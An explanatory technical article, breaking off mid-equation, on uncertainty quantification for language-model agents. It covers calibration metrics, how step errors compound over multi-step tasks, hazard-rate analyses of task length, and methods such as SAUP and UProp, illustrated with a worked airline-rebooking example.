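# Uncertainty quantification for language-model agents and multi-step tool use

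## What agents are uncertain about, and how confidence is scored

Uncertainty quantification assigns a prediction a number for how likely it is to be right. For language models, researchers developed it mainly on question answering, where a method estimates the chance that a model's answer is correct. Many language models now work as agents, which act many times during a task and can make a wrong booking or damage a record as well as write a wrong sentence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) assembled a core of 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and found almost no work on agents from before 2024.

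The most important number for an agent is the chance that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. A good estimate, available early enough, can determine whether the agent should continue, check something, ask a question or hand the task to a person.

### An agent that rebooks a flight

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment and sees the results. Most of its actions are tool calls. A tool is software that a developer makes available to the model, such as a database query, and a tool call consists of the tool's name and values for its arguments. According to OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the code and sends back the output, and the model then either answers or makes another call.

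Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a Friday flight from Boston to Chicago "to the weekend, as cheaply as you can". At some point the agent might make this call:

```
search_direct_flight(origin="BOS", destination="ORD", date="2026-12-12")
```

The arguments are invented. The tool's name is real: it is one of fourteen airline tools that *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists from τ²-bench, a test suite for customer-service agents. The list of flights and fares that comes back is an observation. So is an error message, or a reply from the customer. One action together with the observation that follows it makes a step, and the rebooking takes five:

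1. Read the request and settle what the customer wants.
2. Look up the booking (`get_reservation_details`).
3. Search fares (`search_direct_flight`).
4. Choose a flight.
5. Change the booking and pay (`update_reservation_flights`).

Reading and choosing involve no tool. They still count as actions, with an empty observation after them, because the agent can get them wrong.

The history $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done through step $t$, and the trajectory is the full record of the attempt, starting with the request. The task ends in either success ($Y=1$) or failure ($Y=0$). Definitions of success are rarely perfect. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, compares the final state of the airline's database with the one correct state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues concede that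 an agent could pass both checks despite breaking the rules, for instance by changing an order without asking the customer to confirm.

Step confidence, $c_t$, is the estimated probability that step $t$ is correct. Trajectory confidence is the estimated probability that $Y=1$ given $h_t$. Step confidence is hard to define because, as Lin and colleagues point out, whether a step met its local goal may depend on what happens later. For example, choosing the Saturday flight is correct only if the customer turns out to be free on Saturday.

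### Where the uncertainty comes from

The request itself may have several valid readings. If a customer asks to fly cheaply on the weekend, they could mean either day, and the price may or may not need to include a checked bag. A more intelligent agent would have the same problem, because only the customer knows what they meant, so the agent should ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each task one label for success and another for whether the request left something open. Separate labels make sense because an agent can succeed on an ambiguous request by guessing the right day.

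Missing knowledge needs a different remedy from an unclear request. In the airline domain of τ-bench, the rules forbid changing a basic economy flight, so the agent has to refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook instead. An agent that doesn't know this rule, or misunderstands it, will go wrong even if the request is clear. It should look the rule up or defer to someone who knows it. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, adds that the agent's own memory can be a source of error, since it may retrieve irrelevant material.

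Statisticians call the ambiguity aleatoric uncertainty and the missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Lin and colleagues give the standard way to separate them. Imagine many models with different parameters $\theta$, all compatible with the training data, each assigning probabilities to an answer $y$ for an input $x$. Then

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta\mid x)$$

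where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The left side is the spread of the models' averaged prediction. On the right, the expected entropy is the spread that remains inside each single model (ambiguity), and the mutual information $I$ is the extent to which the models disagree with one another (ignorance). The trouble is that a company deploys one model. With nothing to disagree with, $I$ is zero, and the formula books all the ignorance as ambiguity. Practical methods therefore use stand-ins for the missing ensemble.

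Tools and the environment add uncertainty that inspecting the model cannot reveal. For example, a fare search may return yesterday's price. The agent sees the airline's database only through its tools, which do not catch every mistake. In τ-bench, paying with a card that is not on the customer's profile produces the error "payment not found", but entering the wrong number of paid bags produces no error because the baggage rules exist only in the written policy. The classical categories of uncertainty are also harder to separate here, since a noisy observation can seem purely random even though repeating the query reduces the noise.

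Finally, an error in one step can carry over into later ones. Suppose the customer has two bookings to Chicago and the agent opens the wrong one. It may then search fares, choose one and pay without further error, but the result is useless because the booking is wrong. *LProp* (2026) describes how an agent that passes on a result without its uncertainty can treat a tentative judgment as established in later steps. The same problem occurs in multi-agent systems when one agent accepts another's confident claim.

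High uncertainty at one step may mean that an agent doesn't know the right action, or only that several actions are right. For example, if two Saturday flights cost the same, a model may split its probability evenly between them, and either choice is right. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists this ambiguity as an open problem.

### The probability of a trajectory

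Oh and colleagues put these sources into one formula. They write the probability of a trajectory $\mathcal{F}_{\le T}$ of $T$ steps as

$$P(\mathcal{F}_{\le T})=P(E_0,O_0)\prod_{i=1}^{T}P_{\pi,\mathcal{T}}(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})\;P(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)$$

$A_i$ is the action at step $i$, and $O_i$ is the observation that follows it. $E_i$ is the state of the environment, which consists of the interaction log, which the agent can see, and the database, which it can see only in part. $\pi$ is the language model, and $\mathcal{T}$ is its set of tools.

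The initial term, $P(E_0,O_0)$, is the probability that this task arises and that the customer words it this way, so it includes ambiguity in the request. The action term, $P_{\pi,\mathcal{T}}(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})$, is the probability that the model chooses this action at this point in the conversation, such as searching for Saturday instead of Sunday. The observation term, $P(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)$, is the probability that the tool or the customer responds this way to that action. There is no separate term for the state because a fixed rule computes it from the previous state, observation and action.

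The observation term does not measure the agent's own uncertainty about what it will observe next. In τ-bench, the call and the database contents fully determine a tool's output, so the term equals 1 for every tool call, and only the simulated customer is random. The agent still cannot predict the fares, because it does not know what the database holds. Its uncertainty depends on what it believes about the hidden part of $E_i$, which the formula takes as given. Oh and colleagues also warn that their formulation may not suit unreliable observations or an environment that changes randomly. Live airfares would be an example of the latter.

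Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum: uncertainty about the request, plus an action part and an observation part for every step. Oh and colleagues want this total to be lower, on average, for trajectories that succeed. Nothing in the algebra ensures it. An agent that opens the wrong booking every single time follows a highly probable trajectory to a certain failure. The chance of success is a different quantity, the summed probability of all continuations that end with the right booking, and nobody can list those. (Multiplying step confidences is a popular shortcut, with problems of its own that the next section takes up.)

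### Raw signals of confidence

In practice, estimates start from one of four signals.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model computes for each token, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. Low values mean that other continuations were nearly as likely. These probabilities require no extra computation, but many providers do not release them. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

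Measuring agreement among repeated samples does not require such access. It involves running the same step several times and counting how often the same action comes out, which takes a lot of computation when a task has fifty steps. It also requires a rule for deciding whether two actions are the same, based on their consequences as well as their wording.

A model can also state a probability when asked, which researchers call verbalized confidence. This method takes little compute and works with any model, but has little theory behind it. The stated probabilities tend to be too high. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in physical or simulated surroundings and found that the models overestimated how much they had completed, even after the run had ended.

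Some methods score confidence by training a predictor on past trajectories with known outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), for example, reduces each trajectory to 48 numbers, some of which describe how confidence changes from step to step, and fits a model that predicts the probability of success from them.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Whatever the signal, the result is a probability that can be compared with the outcome. The table below shows ten invented rebookings. Before paying for each one, the agent forecast its probability of success. The last two columns are for a second forecaster that always gives 0.6.

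| Rebooking | Agent's forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Constant forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | success | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.6 | failure | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | success | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.9 | failure | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.6 | success | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.6 | failure | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.9 | success | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
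| 8 | 0.6 | success | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.9 | success | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.6 | failure | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Calibration is agreement between forecasts and frequencies. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a forecaster perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ it uses, the success rate among the cases with forecast $v$ is $v$. The agent is not perfectly calibrated, since four of the five cases at 0.9 succeeded (0.8) and two of the five at 0.6 did (0.4).

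Expected calibration error (ECE) averages those gaps, weighting each group by its share of the cases. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and the groups are equal in size, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Real forecasts take many values, so the analyst has to sort them into bins first. The choice of bins affects the score because overestimates and underestimates within a wide bin cancel out, and different binnings can reverse the ranking of two methods.

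The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. It needs no bins, and lower scores are better. The agent's squared errors add up to 2.25, for a score of 0.225. More than a third of the 2.25 comes from rebooking 4, which failed despite the agent's high confidence.

AUROC measures only how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counted as half. Here, 6 successes and 4 failures make 24 pairs. The agent ranks 12 correctly, ties 10 and gets 2 wrong, so its AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. Oh and colleagues computed AUROC for token probabilities, entropy and verbalized confidence in two domains of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and got values from 0.47 to 0.69. Those models are no longer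 the best available, but the results are a reason for caution about taking uncertainty methods from question answering and averaging their scores over a trajectory. Long trajectories often fail more and also accumulate more uncertainty, so even a signal with a decent AUROC may measure little more than length.

### Why a calibrated forecast can be useless

Six of the ten rebookings succeeded. The rival that always forecasts 0.6 has only one group of forecasts, whose success rate is also 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated. So is any constant forecast equal to the average success rate. But a constant forecast gives failures and successes the same number. If the airline wants a person to review the doubtful cases, any cut-off sends the reviewer all ten cases or none. With the agent's badly calibrated forecasts, reviewing the five cases at 0.6 catches three of the four failures.

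| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| The agent's, with 0.9 changed to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

ECE alone ranks the useless constant forecast above the agent. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, and a classical decomposition explains why. The score equals the variance of the outcomes (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.025 for the agent), minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones (0.04 for the agent). The agent therefore scores 0.225, while the constant forecast, with no penalty and no credit, scores 0.24. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that calibration is harder to achieve for more informative forecasts.

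The last row shows how easy it is to get a good ECE. Anyone who knows the success rates can relabel the forecasts to match them without changing the order of the cases. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, in which GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished code repairs on 100 programming tasks. Its average forecast was 73% and the success rate was 35%, with an ECE of 0.42, a Brier score of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.58. Fitting a simple curve from stated to observed probabilities cut the ECE to 0.01. But a curve that preserves the order of the forecasts leaves the AUROC at 0.58, and its 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70 includes 0.5, the score for guessing. A constant forecast of 35% would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, far better than the model's 0.40.

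*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that ECE can also rate a forecaster who reports the true chances of success as worse than one who always gives the same answer. Suppose the true chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each true chance never uses the same number twice, so every group contains one case, whose success rate is 0 or 1, and the measured ECE is at least one third. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. Binning reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The expected Brier score, by contrast, is lowest for the forecaster who reports the true chances.

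Calibration is still necessary because AUROC depends only on how confidence scores are ranked, while decisions that weigh possible losses depend on the scores' actual values. Gopalan and Hu use the example of an umbrella. If carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet is a loss of 0.9, the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. This rule is the best use of any calibrated forecast, even one far from the true probabilities. An airline weighing a minute of a clerk's time against a wrong booking also needs calibrated probabilities, and it needs them before the payment goes through. Some evaluations therefore measure calibration at several points along a trajectory.

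## How errors at single steps combine over a trajectory

The simplest way to estimate the chance that a whole task succeeds is to multiply the chances that each step succeeds. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a five-step rebooking without error with probability $0.99^5$, or about 95%, and a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

| Steps in the task | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
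|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The same arithmetic gives the longest task an agent can finish at a required success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this length as $H_s\approx\ln s/\ln p$, where $p$ is the success rate per step and $s$ the required rate for the task. An agent that must succeed half the time can complete about 69 steps if its success rate per step is 99%, and about 693 if it is 99.9%. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

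The table is based on the assumptions that all steps are equally hard, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that a single error ruins the task. None of these holds for a rebooking. Choosing a flight is harder than looking up a booking, opening the wrong booking ruins every later step, and an agent that searches the wrong date can search again. Unequal difficulty is easy to handle by multiplying the steps' individual success probabilities, but dependence between steps and recovery from errors are harder to account for.

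### Dependence between steps

Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that multiplying calibrated step forecasts can give the wrong probability of task success. Suppose a task has two steps, which both succeed if a single fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a forecast of 0.5 is calibrated for both. The product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the forecasts are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

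For two steps, the missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates of the steps. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81, but a correlation of 0.5 raises the actual chance that both steps succeed to 0.855. With more than two steps, even knowing the correlations between all pairs isn't enough to calculate the chance that every step succeeds. Methods such as SAUP and UProp, which the next section describes, try to account for what passes from one step to the next.

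An agent's successes at different steps can easily be positively correlated, both because early errors cause later ones and because tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent that has just got a step right is probably working on an easy task. Suppose half of an airline's customers have simple bookings, on which the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and half have complicated ones, on which it gets each step right 90% of the time. The average success rate per step is 94.5%, which multiplied over 20 steps gives 32%. The real chance of 20 correct steps is 82% for simple bookings and 12% for complicated ones, which averages 47%. Multiplying the average success rates underestimates the chance of success, even though no error in this example causes another.

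### The hazard

Multiplication does work with the right numbers. Let $Y_t=1$ if step $t$ is correct, and let $R$ be the probability that all $T$ steps are correct. By the chain rule of probability,

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(Y_t=1\mid \text{steps }1,\dots,t-1\text{ correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

The hazard, $\lambda_t$, is the chance of failing at step $t$ given no failure before it. This equation is exact no matter how the steps depend on one another. In the airline example, the hazard falls from 5.5% at the first step to 2.2% at the twenty-first because most of the complicated bookings have already failed and the remaining runs are mostly simple ones, not because the agent has improved.

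Lin and colleagues also derive how far the right number at step $k$, which they call $q_k$, lies from the plain success rate $p_k$:

$$q_k=p_k+\rho_k\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1\Big)\,p_k(1-p_k)}$$

$R_{k-1}$ is the chance that all earlier steps were correct, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and a clean record before it. The first factor under the root grows as clean records become rarer. With a success rate of 95% and a correlation of 0.1, the gap is 0.7 percentage points when 90% of runs are still clean and 4.4 points when only 20% are. A weak correlation that hardly matters in a five-step task can therefore distort the estimate for a long one.

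Measuring hazards takes many trajectories, because an estimate for step 50 can use only those with no error in the first 49 steps. At a constant hazard of 5% per step, that leaves about 81 out of every 1,000.

The chain rule also gives the probability that every step is correct, which equals the probability of success only if no step can repair an earlier error. To avoid this restriction, Lin and colleagues describe counting a step as correct whenever the task can still succeed after it, which makes the product equal the probability of success by definition. But an agent that has just chosen the Saturday flight cannot tell whether success is still possible, and estimating that is as hard as the original problem.

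### When the stated confidences are wrong

So far the numbers have been true success rates. An agent has only its stated confidences, $c_t$, and if these are too high, multiplying them compounds the excess. An agent that states 95% at each of four steps and is right 78% of the time arrives at 81% for the task, where the product of the true rates is 37%. The total error splits into two parts:

$$\prod_t c_t-R=\Big(\prod_t c_t-\prod_t p_t\Big)-\Big(R-\prod_t p_t\Big)$$

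The first bracket is the effect of misjudged steps and the second is the effect of dependence. Overconfidence makes the first bracket positive and positive dependence makes the second positive, but the second is subtracted, so the two effects partly cancel.

To measure both, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, chains of four unrelated questions, which were school mathematics problems from GSM8K or trivia from TriviaQA. The model answered each chain either in one conversation or in four separate ones. Each condition had 150 chains, and a chain succeeded if all four answers were right.

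| Questions | Conversation | Step accuracy | Step ECE | Chains fully correct | ECE of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | shared | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K | separate | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA | shared | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| TriviaQA | separate | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Multiplying the confidences made the calibration error two to three times as large. In the shared GSM8K condition, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, the product of the true step success rates was 0.372, and the real trajectory success rate was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring dependence between steps lowered it by 0.048. A simple regression on summaries of the confidences, such as their mean, minimum and product, cut the trajectory ECE to between 0.04 and 0.18 without modelling dependence.

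The design removed nearly every cause of dependence between errors, and no answer fed into a later question, so this doesn't show that dependence is unimportant for agents. Only the shared GSM8K condition had a measurable correlation between errors (0.089, 95% interval 0.023 to 0.159), and with four conditions tested, one such result could be chance.

### Errors in a simulated household

In ALFWorld, a simulator in which an agent does household chores, each action changes what the agent can do next. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, for 512 episodes of at most 50 steps. The episodes covered 134 games, most of which the model played several times. The simulator includes a hand-written planner that can find a route to the goal from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not make the planner's remaining route longer.

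Multiplying the true success rates of the individual steps gave a 0.490 chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the real figure was 0.622. At 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the real figure was 0.274. The product was too low in both cases, as expected if successes at different steps are positively dependent.

Repeating the same game holds difficulty fixed, which helps show how much of this dependence comes from errors causing later errors. Within a single game, the correlation between a correct step and an error-free record before it was 0.035, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Across all games it was 0.079, so much of the dependence probably reflects the mixture of easy and hard games, as in the airline example. The within-game correlation rose to 0.395 when Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct only if it made progress. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation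 was 0.265 under this stricter rule, with no clear correlation under the lenient rule. The lenient rule counted 96% of Llama's steps as correct, which leaves few errors to correlate.

Unlike in the question chains, both models' stated step confidences in ALFWorld were too low on average, which is a second reason that multiplying them underestimates the chance of an error-free run. Their forecasts for the whole episode, however, were too high in the late steps. Although the step confidences were low on average, the records of each episode's first error show that they were not low at the right moments.

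| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an error | 201 of 512 | 258 of 416 |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Confidence stated at that step | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Planner's route later returned to its earlier length | 60% | 63% |
| Episode still succeeded | 10% | 8% |

In most of these episodes the agent got back to where it had been before the error, but it still failed nine times out of ten. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the error, which count towards the limit of 50. That is plausible, but hard games may also cause both early errors and failures, and these figures do not separate the two explanations. A higher limit would turn many of these failures into successes if the limit is the main cause, but few if difficulty is.

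The figures also imply that an agent can fail without making an error. Qwen succeeded in 51% of all episodes, or about 263, and only about 20 of those contained an error. The other 243 or so successes came from the 311 error-free episodes, so about a fifth of those episodes failed. An agent can, for example, wander through a kitchen until its steps run out without ever moving further from the goal. The chance that all steps are correct therefore differs from the chance of success here, and neither can safely be substituted for the other.

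### Models that see their own mistakes

Errors can also cause further errors without changing the environment. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

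To find out why accuracy falls over long conversations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history contained no errors, which suggests that length itself lowers accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 lost almost no accuracy from length alone over 100 turns, but still did worse when the history contained errors.

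The two effects change a forecast in different ways. Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it cannot change the hazard, which is the chance of a first error. If a single error ruins the task, self-conditioning does not affect success, but it still lowers the average accuracy of later steps, so multiplying those averages underestimates the chance of success. In tasks where the agent could have recovered from an error, self-conditioning makes success less likely. The length effect raises the hazard and makes success less likely in both kinds of task.

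Qwen3 models avoided self-conditioning when they wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Removing old turns from the history also helped the models that did not reason, but this works only when the agent no longer needs those turns. Asking models to check their earlier answers was less reliable, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

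It is less certain how common the effect is in real agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct in such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a useless search because it cannot generate an alternative, rather than because it has seen its earlier attempts.

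### Failure rates and the length of a task

Most real tasks have no agreed list of steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR estimated each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. A more recent analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The longest horizons are now hard to estimate precisely. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, it noted that the set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

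Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate explains the original data. In this model, an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The agent is highly reliable only on short tasks, because the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a ten-hour half-life, that is under nine minutes.

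A constant hazard fits the data only approximately. It implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes and the measured one was 15. Across models, METR found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons. Success rates therefore fall faster than a constant hazard predicts on short tasks and more slowly on long ones.

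Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, $S(t)=\exp\{-(t/s)^\kappa\}$, where $S(t)$ is the chance of finishing a task of length $t$ and $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $\kappa=1$ and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa<1$. The fitted $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model and for the human testers. Hamilton concluded that agents overcome their problems over time rather than accumulate errors. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis.

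But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve, just as the mixture of simple and complicated bookings produced a falling hazard. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that such curves cannot rule it out, because a fit with $\kappa<1$ is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Hamilton's optimistic reading therefore does not follow from the fit.

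Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the hazard changes within tasks. If the hazard is constant, an agent succeeds twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If two successes in a row are more common than that, the hazard rises within tasks. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For several of the strongest models, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard, but this result disappeared for all ten of the strongest models in the newer dataset when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people.

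All these readings treat a long task as a short task with more added at the end, so that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with Qwen3-8B, which had to compute a chain of numbers, each from the one before, using coefficients listed in the prompt. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a further experiment, Zhao traced most of the difference to the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

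These were arithmetic exercises with no tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. Still, the same step can be less reliable inside a longer job, so multiplying step success rates measured on short tasks can overestimate success on long ones. Splitting the job may help, although an agent would first have to verify the intermediate result. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to the level of the short version.

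## Methods that carry uncertainty from step to step

Simple ways to combine step confidences into a single number for the trajectory include taking their product, mean or minimum, or using only the confidence of the first or last step. The table shows the result of each rule for an invented example in which an agent rebooks a flight. The agent's confidence is 0.90 in reading the request, 0.99 in looking up the booking, 0.95 in searching fares, 0.60 in choosing a flight and 0.98 in paying. The last column shows the results when 15 routine steps, each with a confidence of 0.98, are added before the payment.

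| Rule | Five steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First step | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Last step | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.37 |

If the five confidences are true success rates, the chance that all five steps are correct is at most 0.60, the chance for the weakest step, and at least 0.42, because the five error probabilities add up to 0.58. These limits hold however the steps depend on one another, and only the minimum and the product fall within them.

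The other rules may still rank trajectories usefully, though the mean hides one doubtful step among many routine ones. The first step's confidence is available before the agent has done any damage. The last step's confidence can draw on the whole history, but an agent that has opened the wrong booking may still be confident about how to pay for it. All of these rules ignore how uncertainty at one step affects later steps. A later section covers an independent test of them.

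### Weighting steps by the situation

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, multiplied each step's uncertainty by a weight for the agent's situation before merging the steps. The published version is *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The uncertainty of step $i$, $U_i$, is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the agent's written reasoning and action. With weights $W_i$ and $N$ steps, the score is a root mean square:

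$$U_{\text{agent}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

Lin and colleagues summarise this as a plain weighted sum, but the squaring gives large values more influence. If uncertainty is one minus the confidence, the rebooking above has a mean uncertainty of 0.12 and an unweighted root mean square of 0.19.

The weights come from two distances. One measures how much the record so far has drifted from the original question, and the other measures how poorly an observation fits the action before it. A small language model trained to find answers in passages scores how well the texts match, and the inverse of its score is the distance. The simplest weight is the sum of the two distances. The learned version feeds them into a hidden Markov model, which infers whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track, since this condition can't be observed directly. Training this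 model requires people to label the condition at each step of the example trajectories.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that require several facts, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives AUROC for the best single-step method, the unweighted root mean square, and SAUP with learned weights.

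| Questions | Model | Best single-step method | Unweighted | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.669 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 70B | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.638 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
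| StrategyQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |

The advertised gain of "up to 20%" comes from a StrategyQA test of only 229 questions, where nearly all of the improvement came from the weights and merging alone added little. The two distances may predict failure there even without the token probabilities. If so, SAUP would be more a detector of irrelevant search results than a method for propagating uncertainty.

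Training on hand-labelled data also helped less than the table suggests. The plain sum of distances, which needs no labels, beat the learned weights on StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B (0.809 against 0.783). On HotpotQA with GPT-4o, the best result (0.797) came from weights that simply increased towards the end of the trajectory. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that labelling is costly and may not generalise to complex environments.

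More fundamentally, a weight can only amplify uncertainty the agent already has. If the agent opens the wrong booking with 99% confidence, that step's uncertainty is 0.01, and the step would need a weight of 40 to count as much as the doubtful choice of flight.

### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) tried to derive the influence of earlier steps from information theory instead of training weights. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a Saturday or a Sunday flight, and then pays for the one it chose. An observer cannot predict which flight the agent will pay for until it has chosen, after which the payment is certain. *UProp* calls uncertainty intrinsic if it remains after all earlier decisions have been made, and extrinsic if it comes from those decisions.

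Let $x$ be the request and $y_t$ the decision at step $t$. The entropy of that decision, seen from the start of the task, splits into the two parts:

$$H(y_t\mid x)=\underbrace{H(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)}_{\text{intrinsic}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}I(y_t;y_i\mid y_{i+1:t-1},x)}_{\text{extrinsic}}$$

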